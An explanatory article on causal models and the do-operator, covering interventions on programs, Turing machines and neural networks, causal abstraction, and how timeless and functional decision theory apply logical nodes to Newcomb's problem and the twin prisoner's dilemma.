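# Whether the do-operator can represent interventions on logical or computational nodes

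## Causal interventions, deterministic algorithms and Newcomb's problem

The do-operator is a notation in causal inference, the study of how to reason about causes with mathematical models. Writing do(X = x) means supposing that something outside a system sets the variable X to the value x. One can then use a model of the system to work out what the other variables would be. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the operator its usual form. Statisticians and epidemiologists use it for questions such as how many patients would recover if all of them took a drug. Some decision theorists also apply it to "logical nodes", variables that stand for mathematical facts such as the output of an algorithm on a given input. They disagree with their critics, and among themselves, about whether this makes sense.

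Suppose a deterministic computer program controls a robot that can take one or both of two boxes. On its present input, the program will return "two boxes". What would have happened if it had returned "one box"? Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, so the question seems ill-defined at first glance. But a program that chooses by comparing its options has to work out what would happen under each option it will not take.

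If a robot's program returns "two boxes" on some input, we can suppose in two ways that the robot takes one box instead. We can suppose a fault in the robot, such as a stray particle flipping a bit, or we can suppose that the program returns "one box" on that input wherever it runs. The difference matters when a second computer runs the same program, perhaps to predict the robot. A fault in the robot leaves the second computer's answer unchanged. If the program itself returns "one box", both answers change, but this supposition contradicts what anyone could check by running the program.

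### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that specify how their values depend on one another. Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values follow from the equations. Every variable has a range of possible values, and every endogenous variable X has a function that takes the values of all the other variables and returns a value for X. The written equation usually omits most of these other variables because they make no difference to X. If the dependencies contain no cycles, each choice of values for the exogenous variables determines a unique solution for the endogenous ones. The causal graph shows these dependencies by drawing an arrow into each variable from its "parents", the variables in its equation.

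The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the equations are:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done (also 3). The operation do(Flame = 1) replaces the equation for Flame with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level is still 3 because its equation has not changed, and we do not infer that somebody turned the knob down. This is possible because the equations have a direction. Sjölander (2026) stresses in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that causation goes from the right-hand side to the left and not back, which is why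 he writes ":=" instead of "=".

Someone could intervene on the flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The philosopher James Woodward takes an intervention to be a causal process that operates independently of the other variables in the model, as when a coin flip decides which patients receive a drug. One can also follow David Lewis and imagine a minor miracle. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) describes an early version of Pearl's framework, in which each variable has a companion that is either idle or forces the variable to a value regardless of its parents. Heckerman and Shachter object that one must already know a good deal about causes to recognise such an "atomic" intervention. Suppose we want to know whether wealth makes people happy, and we give someone a large sum that they know is stolen. For most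 people this affects happiness directly as well as through wealth, so it is not an atomic intervention on wealth. A real intervention matches do(X = x) only when it affects the rest of the system through X alone.

The formal definition of the do-operator is more permissive than any of these physical interpretations. Replacing an equation yields a new model with its own solution, whether or not anything in the world could cause the replacement. Any argument for applying the operator to mathematical facts has to rely on the formal definition, since no physical action can change a sum.

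### Observing a value and setting it

When the exogenous variables have probabilities, Pr(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y once one has observed that X is x, while Pr(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y once something has set X to x. Observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of rain, but not if somebody has built an airtight box around the barometer and forced the reading, as in an example from *Quantum Causal Models* (2019).

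The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with numbers. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, and she cannot tell when. On deficient days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and suffers a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each has probability 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines, nor migraines bananas. Over 1,000 typical days, this comes to:

| | Days | Banana days | Migraines on banana days | Migraines on all days |
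|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | 200 | 180 | 162 | 180 |
| Not deficient | 800 | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 170 | 260 |

Someone who learns that Cheryl ate a banana should put the probability of a migraine at 170/260, or about 0.65. On days without a banana, it is 90/740, or about 0.12. But suppose a friend makes her eat a banana every morning. The deficiency is no more common than before, and she still has a migraine on 260 days out of 1,000. So the probability of a migraine is 0.26 given either do(banana) or do(no banana). Eating a banana is normally evidence of the deficiency, but the intervention cuts the arrow from deficiency to banana, so a banana she is made to eat is not.

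The table relies on the Markov condition. In plain words: once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, nothing else tells us more about it, except its own effects. Once we know whether Cheryl is deficient today, hearing about the banana adds nothing about the migraine, which is why 90% of the 180 deficient banana days bring one. The condition lets us write the joint probability as a product with one factor per variable:

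Pr(K, B, M) = Pr(K) × Pr(B | K) × Pr(M | K)

where K is the deficiency, B the banana and M the migraine. To intervene on B, delete the factor Pr(B | K) and put B at its new value in whatever remains. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the condition holds whenever the unmodelled influences on the different variables are independent of one another. It can fail when variables overlap in meaning. If X, Y and Z are independent, the sums X + Y and Y + Z will still be correlated, and no causal relation between the two sums accounts for it.

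The extreme case matters most for deterministic programs, and *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a minimal example of it with a machine-checked proof. A common cause U is 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy it (X = U and Y = U). Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, whereas setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at p. If U is 0, the equations imply X = 0, so adding X = 1 would contradict them. The do-operator avoids the contradiction by removing X = U before it sets X to 1. It can therefore handle a supposition that the intact model rules out, but only because it can discard the equation for X while keeping Y = U.

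The conditional probability Pr(Y | X = x) is defined as Pr(Y and X = x) divided by Pr(X = x), so it is undefined when X = x has probability zero. The do-operator involves no such division. The expression do(X = x) does not denote an event in the original probability space, which is why the Stanford entry calls the notation with the vertical bar misleading.

Questions about what *would have* happened need one more step, because we usually know something about what did happen. The standard procedure first updates the probabilities of the exogenous variables on everything observed, then replaces the equation for X and computes the result from the altered equations. The result therefore still takes into account the evidence about what actually happened.

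### Functions, programs and runs

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, a program is a text that computes a function, and a run is one physical execution of that text. Addition, for example, is a function that many programs compute. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, models an agent's decision algorithm as a function, but notes that for some purposes a finer notion is useful, on which different algorithms can share the same input-output pairs. A program is also distinct from its runs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, software cannot be identified with any concrete realisation of it, and it need not cease to exist when every physical copy is destroyed.

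The steps inside an algorithm can form a causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), a paper on interpreting neural networks, treats a task as a function and an algorithm for the task as a deterministic causal model whose nodes compute intermediate values. Without intervention, the algorithm's output must equal the function's value. Setting an intermediate node to a different value may make the output differ from the function's value for that input, but it doesn't change the function.

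Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use pocket calculators to make a related point. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. A cosmic ray might strike one of them and make it show something else. That would be a physical event in one run, with its own causes, and it could have gone otherwise. The sum itself could not have been different, and neither could the output of any other fixed function on a fixed input. This also holds for a program that consults a clock or a random number generator, if we count the reading as part of the input.

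If a claim such as "this function returns 'one box' on this input" is false, it is mathematically impossible, as Kocurek says of decision algorithms in particular. A conditional that begins with such an impossible claim is called a "counterpossible". Halpern raises the difficulty for causal models, where all mathematical facts are ordinarily understood to hold in every model, so an agent cannot be uncertain about them. A variable for the position of a robot's arm avoids this problem because the position is a physical fact, even when a deterministic program controls the arm.

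### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Under both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The theories differ in the probabilities they use to calculate it. EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act, so the best act is the one that would be the best news to learn one had performed. CDT uses probabilities that reflect only what the act would cause. In Sjölander's notation, with A for the act and U for utility, EDT maximises E(U | A = a) and CDT maximises E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility that would result from setting A to a. The latter expectation is also written E(U | do(A = a)).

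If Cheryl values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20, EDT scores eating the banana at about −12 and abstaining at about −2.4, so it recommends abstaining. CDT scores them at −4.2 and −5.2, so it recommends eating. The better-known "smoking lesion" problem has the same structure, with an imaginary lesion that makes people both fond of smoking and prone to cancer.

CDT predates the do-operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to work from the 1970s and early 1980s. In that work, Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", and Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends on the agent's acts. These versions agree on the problems below.

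The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It adds a predictor to the robot's situation. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. She has already made her prediction and left.

| Opaque box | Agent leaves the $1,000 | Agent takes both boxes |
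|---|---|---|
| Full (predictor expected one box) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty (predictor expected both) | $0 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent's expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking one box, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on taking both. EDT therefore favours one box, as it does with these payoffs for any accuracy above 50.05%. In CDT, the act has no causal effect on the contents of the opaque box, so the probability p that the box is full is the same under do(one box) and do(two boxes). Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

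CDT also gives a definite answer to the question about the robot. We know that its program returned "two boxes", so if the predictor ran a copy of the program, she got the same answer and left the opaque box empty. Replacing the equation for the robot's act does not change what is in the box, so the robot would have left with nothing if it had taken one box. If we instead suppose that the program returned "one box" in the predictor's copy too, the robot would have left with a million.

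*Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* questions whether choosing is the same as intervening in the technical sense. If an agent's disposition fully determines the act, as with a robot, no independent factor exists that could set the act to another value, yet the agent still faces a choice. Conversely, a random electromagnetic fluctuation in an agent's muscles could count as an intervention, but nobody would call it the agent's doing. The essay concludes that CDT is better off without interventions and can instead average over hypotheses about the boxes, as Lewis did. This objection applies if do(A = a) has to name an event that might occur. It has less force against someone who uses the operator only as a rule for rewriting equations, though that person must still explain why the rewritten equations should guide a choice.

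In the prisoner's dilemma two agents each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein let two identical deterministic agents play it once, each knowing that the other is identical. One agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Gibbard and Harper, and also Lewis, observed that this is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's act in place of the opaque box. In the causal graph, both acts have arrows into the agent's payoff but there is no arrow between them, so an intervention on the agent's act does not change the twin's act. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. Under CDT, the expected payoff is 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p for cooperation and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defection, so the agent defects.

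Under EDT, the agent treats its own act as evidence of the twin's. Conditional on cooperating, the agent is certain to get 2, and conditional on defecting, it is certain to get 1, so it cooperates. (An agent already certain of defecting could not make this comparison, because it would have to condition on cooperating, which has probability zero.) The agent may cooperate even if the match is imperfect. If the other player matches the agent's act with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q for cooperating and 3 − 2q for defecting, so the agent cooperates when q is above three quarters. At 80%, the figure that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses for a partner who thinks much as the agent does, the expected payoffs are 1.6 and 1.4.

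CDT's calculation gives weight to the payoffs 3 and 0, which cannot occur when both players run the same program on the same input without error. Causal decision theorists do not consider this a flaw, because neither act influences the other and each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the two acts are logically connected, though not causally. They consider a graph with an added node for the shared algorithm's output and arrows from it to both acts. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives 1. This intervention replaces the node's equation, just as CDT replaces the equation for a single act.

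## Overriding a computation while it runs

Suppose a stray particle flips a bit in the robot's memory, so that it takes one box although its program returns "two boxes" on that input. The do-operator handles this supposition without difficulty. It is a *computational intervention*, which sets a variable inside one run of a program and leaves the function that the program was written to compute as it is. A program of two lines is enough to show how this works:

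- x := 2 + 3
- y := 2x

An undisturbed run ends with x = 5 and y = 10. Read as a structural causal model, the program has two variables with one equation each. The operation do(x = 6) replaces the first equation with x := 6 and leaves the second alone, so y becomes 12. This doesn't require supposing that 2 + 3 is 6, because the first line stores a number in x, and the intervention changes the stored number. A programmer can do the same thing with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program between steps, by writing 6 into x after the first line has run and then letting the program continue.

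If the programmer wrote 6 into x before the first line ran, that line would overwrite the 6 with 5. A definition of intervention for programs therefore has to block later writes to x or say at which step the change happens, and both kinds of definition exist.

### Turing machines as causal models

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules determine what the head writes, where it moves and which state the machine enters next, given the current state and the symbol under the head. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) uses Turing machines for complete generality, since one can translate programs in any ordinary style into them.

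The machine becomes a causal model if we treat each tape cell as a variable whose value is the symbol in it. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) takes its definition of an intervention from Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017). To intervene, we set the chosen cells to the chosen values, then run the machine while ignoring every attempt to write to those cells. The modified machine is also a Turing machine. In the two-line program, the cell for x holds 6 from the start, the attempt to write 5 has no effect, and the second line reads 6.

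In a structural causal model without cycles, holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else, but in a program it can change other variables. Ibeling and Icard give an example in which a program simulates what would happen if Alf were in trouble. His neighbours Bea and Cam each look to see whether the other is already helping, find nobody there, and both set off without checking again. If "Bea is going" is held true throughout the simulation, Cam sees Bea on her way and stays at home. The intervention leaves the final value of Bea's variable the same, but changes the earlier value that Cam's decision depended on. Separate variables for "Bea is going at the start" and "Bea is going at the end" would remove the anomaly.

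A program can test whether someone is holding one of its cells fixed. It tries to flip the cell and then reads it, and if the value has not changed, an intervention is in force. A programmer can use this test to make a program respond to each intervention in any way, so Ibeling and Icard find that very few laws of conditional reasoning hold for every program. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and intervention, whether the altered program will halt with a given result.

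The anomalies disappear for a restricted class of programs. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) requires that a program write each variable at most once and give every variable a value under every computable intervention. The variables must also have a time order in which influence runs only forwards, and holding a variable at the value it already has must change nothing. Under these conditions, every program has a computable structural causal model that gives the same results under all computable interventions, and every such model has an equivalent program.

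The proof turns equations into a program that computes the variables one by one, working out any earlier variable that an equation needs and skipping any that an intervention has already set. In the other direction, the equation for a variable X gives the value that the program writes to X when all the other variables are held at given values. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) extends the result to programs that use random bits by showing that the equivalence holds once the string of bits is fixed. For programs of this kind, blocking writes to a cell is therefore the same operation as replacing an equation.

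### Interventions at a single step

*Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) specifies the time of the change instead. Each variable in these models has an equation that determines its next value from the previous values of certain variables. A computation is a sequence of assignments of values to all the variables, one per step, or a branching tree if the equations allow several next values. The intervention do(Yⁿ ← y) sets Y to y at step n only, and the usual equation for Y applies again from step n + 1.

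Their simplest example is a counter X with values from 0 to 9. At each step it either goes up by one or falls back to 0, but once it reaches 9 it stays there. A counter that starts at 0 cannot have passed 3 by step 3. Under do(X³ ← 9), it is 9 at step 3 on every branch, and its own equation then keeps it at 9, so an intervention that lasts a single step has a permanent effect.

Gladyshev and colleagues represent a Turing machine with a variable S for its state and a variable Xᵢ for each cell. They number the cells relative to the head, so X₀ is always the cell under the head and X₁ is the next cell to the right. The next state depends on S and X₀. When the head moves right, each Xᵢ takes the previous value of Xᵢ₊₁, except that X₋₁ receives the symbol just written. When the head moves left, the values shift the other way. The equation for a cell therefore needs at most five variables, however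 far the head travels.

They prove that a Turing machine accepts an input exactly when the corresponding causal model does. The model needs infinitely many variables because the tape has no end. A finite number is enough for a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that must stay between two markers on its tape. A further theorem covers nondeterministic Turing machines, whose rules can allow several next moves. The causal model reproduces these machines step by step.

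The theorems establish that temporal causal models can represent anything a Turing machine can compute, but they cover only undisturbed computations. The interventions a model can express also depend on the choice of variables. Gladyshev and colleagues describe an alternative model of a linear bounded automaton with one variable, whose value is the entire configuration of state, head position and tape. It reproduces every computation equally well, but it cannot represent an intervention on the symbol under the head alone. If the cells are instead numbered from the head, the intervention do(X₁⁵ ← 0) changes whichever cell is to the right of the head at step 5, so changing a particular square of the tape requires first working out where the head will be.

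Overriding a computation can show which parts of its input matter. For example, a machine that accepts strings in which 0s and 1s alternate will accept 0101. Setting the second symbol to 0 at step 0 produces 0001, which the machine rejects. The second symbol therefore counts as a cause of the acceptance, because a different value would have prevented it on every branch.

Interventions at later steps can represent "soft errors", in which a cosmic ray or radioactive decay flips a bit without damaging the hardware. Gladyshev and colleagues mention the 2025 recall of 6,000 Airbus aircraft, which followed a claim that intense solar radiation had corrupted flight-control data. It is decidable whether a value at one given step caused a value at another, but not whether an intervention would make a machine eventually halt, because deciding that would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining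 which programs ever stop.

### When an algorithm correctly describes a machine

A real calculator contains transistors and voltages, not variables called x and y, so overriding x has to mean manipulating the voltages. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a high-level algorithm correctly describes a low-level system and which operations on the system count as interventions on the algorithm's variables.

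*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a small circuit. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The low-level system is a neural network with inputs x₁ to x₄, two layers of four units and one output. The first two units of the first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄.

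To check whether the circuit describes the network:

1. Assign a group of low-level variables to each high-level variable, without overlaps. Here the inputs correspond one to one, B₁ gets the first two units, B₂ gets the next two, and C gets the output. The second layer is left over, and the circuit ignores it.
2. Specify which low-level values stand for which high-level value. B₁ is 1 when its two units are equal, which happens in an undisturbed run exactly when x₁ = x₂.
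3. Match the interventions. Setting the first two units to 1 and 0 corresponds to do(B₁ = 0). Setting only the first unit to 1 has no fixed counterpart, because the value of B₁ then depends on the second unit as well.
4. For each matched pair of interventions, compare two calculations. In one, intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the circuit's variables. In the other, perform the corresponding intervention on the circuit and run that.

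The circuit is an abstraction of the network if the two calculations always agree. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the low-level system, H the high-level algorithm and i an intervention on L, while τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, explain why the definition needs a list of allowed interventions. A high-level variable may combine many low-level ones, and some low-level changes amount to only part of an intervention on it.

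A system can give the same outputs as an algorithm for the same inputs without implementing that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit in which D₁ records whether A₁ = A₂, D₂ works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. This circuit computes the same function as the first by a different algorithm, and only interventions on the intermediate variables reveal the difference. Overriding D₁ never affects C, whereas switching B₁ to its other value in the first circuit always changes C.

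The experimenter must also choose which values to give the low-level variables. A value that no input produces, such as 17.3 for some unit, may not represent anything in the algorithm. An *interchange intervention* instead uses values from another run. The experimenter runs the system on a "source" input and records the values of the chosen units, then runs it on a "base" input while holding those units at the recorded values. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the system's.

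Let the base input be 0, 0, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. Let the source input be 1, 0, 0, 0, for which B₁ = 0. If B₁ takes its source value during the base run, B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C becomes 1. In the network, the first two units are 0 and 0 on the base input, and 1 and 0 on the source input. If the circuit describes the network correctly, then holding these units at 1 and 0 during the base run must also switch the network's answer, with all four inputs unchanged.

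In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) run the full test on a larger network that compares triangles, squares and pentagons. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 pairs of a base and a source. When the two intermediate variables take their values from separate sources, the number of combinations rises to 531,441. They built the network by hand to follow the algorithm, and their code confirmed that it did. For systems that follow an algorithm only roughly, they define "interchange intervention accuracy" as the proportion of interchange interventions in which the system's output matches the algorithm's.

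Networks that learn the task from examples are harder to interpret. In one such network, researchers found no separate groups of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but they found the circuit after rotating the coordinates of a layer so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of several units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if any one-to-one recoding is allowed, not just rotations, then under mild conditions every neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even such recodings as implementations in a minimal sense, because they give control over the system. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict how the system will behave on new inputs, which contrived recodings are unlikely to do.

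A calculator's designers decided which voltages stand for which digits, so the problem is less serious there than for a claim that two differently built systems, such as a person and a predictor's model of that person, run the same algorithm.

### Two calculators

A causal model of the two distant calculators adding 6288 and 1048 has variables for each machine's keys, memory and display, and no arrows between the machines. The operation do(first display = 7000) therefore leaves the second display at 7336.

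The first calculator also no longer computes the sum on this run, because these inputs do not add up to 7000. Its circuits have not changed, and without the interference it would show 7336 again. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a similar case in their circuit. If A₃ and A₄ are both 1 and someone sets B₂ to 0, then B₂ misrepresents the inputs as different.

Intervening on both displays would produce two wrong screens, but a third calculator would still show 7336. Every additional device would need its own intervention, because this model contains no variable for the sum itself. Functional decision theorists add one, with arrows to all the displays. This variable differs from those in the models of computation above, where an intervention always acts on a component such as a tape cell, a circuit element or a unit in a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard require a computational model to have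 this kind of causal reading, so they exclude the mathematical theory of recursive functions, which captures only which outputs go with which inputs.

### Four ways to get a different output

Let f(a, b) = 2(a + b), and suppose a program computes it by setting x := a + b, then y := 2x, and then displaying y. With a = 2 and b = 3 the display shows 10. It could have shown 12 for at least four different reasons:

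| What someone alters | How the display comes to show 12 | What stays fixed | Next run, with inputs 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | The screen shows 12 although y is 10 | Input, code, x and y | 18 |
| Memory | x changes from 5 to 6 after the first line | Input, code and the step y := 2x | 18 |
| Code | The first line becomes x := a + b + 1 | Input and the step y := 2x | 20 |
| Input | b is 4 instead of 3 | Code and every step | 18 |

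(The last column assumes that changes to the display, memory and input affect one run only, while the change to the code remains.)

If only the display is wrong, any other part of the machine that uses y still receives 10. If the memory is wrong, y is 12 and the error spreads to everything that depends on y. Changing the input causes no error, since 12 is the correct value of f(2, 4). After a change of code, the machine correctly executes instructions for a different function, 2(a + b + 1).

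In the notation of Gladyshev and colleagues, an altered input is an intervention at step 0 and an altered memory is an intervention at a later step. For altered code, they define a separate "structure intervention", which changes an equation from a given step onwards, as a software patch does. They show that a finite list of altered values cannot always replace a structure intervention. Suppose the equation for X always makes its next value 1. A finite list of interventions can keep X at 0 for a million steps, but X returns to 1 after the last of them. Changing the equation once can keep X at 0 for ever. One can add the display to the model as an ordinary variable that depends on y.

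In all four cases f(2, 3) is still 10, and a second machine with its own input and its own copy of the program still displays 10. The second machine's display would change too if someone edited a master copy of the program before both machines loaded it. Some accounts of choice use this kind of change to source code. The edit is an ordinary physical cause with two effects, and it works by making both machines compute a function other than f.

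## Logical nodes in timeless and functional decision theory

Editing a master copy changes what two machines display because it makes both compute something else. A logical intervention instead supposes that the machines still compute f but that f has a different value. To represent this, the causal graph needs a logical node for the value of f. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that such nodes belong in causal graphs whatever one thinks about decisions.

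### The argument from two calculators

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper and sends them in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. At each place a confederate rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two sums are correlated. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope must hold at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. A graph with only the two local dice and the two sums misses this correlation, but adding the first die as a common parent of the sums captures it. Once we know the number in the envelopes, the two sums are independent.

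Now put a calculator in each place, both set to multiply 678 by 987 and to display the result at times too close together for light to travel between them. We inspect both machines transistor by transistor and confirm that they will carry out this multiplication, but we do not do it ourselves. A reliable source tells us that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. The argument then goes as follows:

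1. For each display, we should give each answer a probability of one half.
2. We expect the displays to agree, so the probability that both show 669186 is also one half. If they were independent, it would be one quarter.
3. Under the Markov condition, a correlation like this requires that one display influence the other or that both have a common cause we have not observed.
4. Neither display influences the other.
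5. The machines' shared physical history, such as the factory that made them both, cannot account for the correlation, because we have already inspected the state in which it left each machine.
6. The graph therefore needs a further common parent. Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of the computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display.

The second step affects how much someone would pay for a bet. Someone who treated the displays as independent would pay up to $25 for a ticket worth $100 if the display in Mongolia shows 669186 and the one on Neptune shows 669168, but Yudkowsky would not pay ten cents for it.

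Some statisticians would reject the first step because the product of two numbers is fixed, not random. He replies that a die roll is also fixed once someone has written it down and sealed it in an envelope, and that people who must act need some measure of confidence even in fixed things. Suppose you had to choose between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. If you had not done the multiplication, you would be sensible to choose the first.

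A different objection to the third step is that a dashed arc between two variables can record their correlation without explaining it. But the joint probability is then no longer a simple product with one factor per variable. Yudkowsky also points out that we do not normally leave such correlations unexplained. If two coins in distant places gave the same results for a thousand tosses, we would look for a cause. In the calculator example, however, we have already examined every possible physical cause.

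### A mathematical fact or a marker of ignorance

The argument works only for a reasoner who has not done the multiplication. Someone who knows that the product is 669186 expects that number on both displays, and has no correlation left to explain. Yudkowsky accepts that a logically omniscient reasoner, who knew everything that follows from her beliefs, would need no nodes for computations. He also denies that the node commits him to a Platonic calculation that changes the physical world. In his view, our uncertainty about computations behaves in a "causelike" way because it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as causes.

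Still, the node has to stand for the product of 678 and 987 itself, rather than our ignorance of it. We can learn the product from a third calculator or with pencil and paper, and either way we then know what both displays will show. Our ignorance explains only why we gave two values a positive probability beforehand. The potassium deficiency in the banana example is similar, since Cheryl's 20% expresses her ignorance of a fact about her own body. But her body could have contained more potassium, whereas the product could not have been a different number.

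The calculator example therefore justifies including a variable whose value is a mathematical fact when we model the beliefs of someone who does not know that fact. It does not show that it makes sense to set the variable to a value it does not have. The node has no parents in this graph, so the do-operator has no arrows to cut. As long as both answers have a positive probability, do(product = 669168) gives the displays the same probabilities as learning that the product is 669168. Once we have done the multiplication and ruled that answer out, conditioning on it is undefined, but the do-operator still yields a world in which both displays show 669168. The calculator example does not require us to consider that world, so a reason for considering it has to come from the theory of choice.

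### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's earlier blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, outlined his theory of choice. Its main idea is to choose as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. The computation must include its inputs so that it has a single output, as 678 × 987 does and "Multiply by X" does not. A decision procedure applied to one particular set of beliefs and circumstances also has a single output.

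His version of Newcomb's problem involves Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, so others can copy it exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, run the copy, and fill the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An observer who has inspected Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., but has not worked out what he will do, expects Andy and the copy to choose alike. As with the calculators, the observer's graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices.

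In timeless decision theory, Andy also uses this graph. He works out how good the result would be for each output his computation might return, then returns the output with the best result. If the output is "one box", the copy also takes one box and Andy gets $1,000,000, and if it is "two boxes", he gets $1,000. Yudkowsky separates the graph from this rule for using it, so someone can accept the graph as a description of what to expect and still choose in another way.

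Yudkowsky complains that causal decision theorists lack this consistency. Imagine that Bob, who follows CDT, has watched a thousand people play. When he sees someone take only the opaque box, he confidently expects it to contain a million dollars. But when his own turn comes, he treats his choice as unrelated to what is in the box. Yudkowsky concludes that Bob uses one graph for everybody else and another for himself. Bob can reasonably answer that he uses a single graph, and that he conditions on other people's acts to predict and intervenes on his own act to choose.

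A second complaint is that Bob imagines something he can see is inconsistent, that two faithful runs of one computation return different results. Yudkowsky concedes that a timeless agent also imagines impossible things, because its computation will return only one of the outputs it considers. He replies that the agent does not yet know which outputs are impossible. This defence relies on the agent's ignorance, as the treatment of the calculators did. Bob's supposition is also inconsistent only if he still assumes that both runs are faithful. If a stray particle can interfere with one run, the results can differ.

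In Yudkowsky's account, the causal decision theorist replies similarly that if an outside force the predictor did not foresee pressed the button for one box, the box would be empty. The timeless decision theorist proposes a different test, which is to take one box and see that it is full. Yudkowsky admits that no observation can decide between the theories on this point, because they make the same predictions about acts that people perform and disagree only about acts that they do not.

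### Genes, shortcuts and imperfect predictors

Timeless and evidential agents both take one box, so Yudkowsky uses a different case to distinguish them. He imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also fond of chewing gum, which slightly protects everyone against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among other people, the figures are 8% and 11%. Because most chewers are carriers, about 90% of all chewers die, compared with about 10% of non-chewers, so deciding to chew is evidence of a higher risk of death.

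He supposes that carriers and non-carriers use two different computations to decide, each with its own node. The gene determines which computation a person's brain carries out, so it has an arrow to the person's act. It has no arrow to either computation, because no gene can change what a fixed computation returns. Setting the carriers' computation to "avoid gum" therefore leaves everyone's genes unchanged and raises the carriers' death rate from 89% to 99%, so a timeless agent chews gum.

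The arrows are less clear when a predictor doesn't run an exact copy of the agent's computation. If the predictor uses a shortcut that provably gives the same answer, much as Gauss summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one, Yudkowsky lets the two computations share a node. If the predictor is only usually right, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He calls this "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that Bayesian networks, the kind of graph he is using, are a poor fit for uncertainty about related mathematical statements.

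### Three places to intervene

The graph does not determine which node an agent should intervene on when it compares its options. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, distinguishes three possibilities. An agent can set its act, as in CDT, its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions, or the output of the algorithm that the circuitry carries out, as in timeless decision theory. In each case it replaces the chosen node's equation and calculates the consequences in the usual way.

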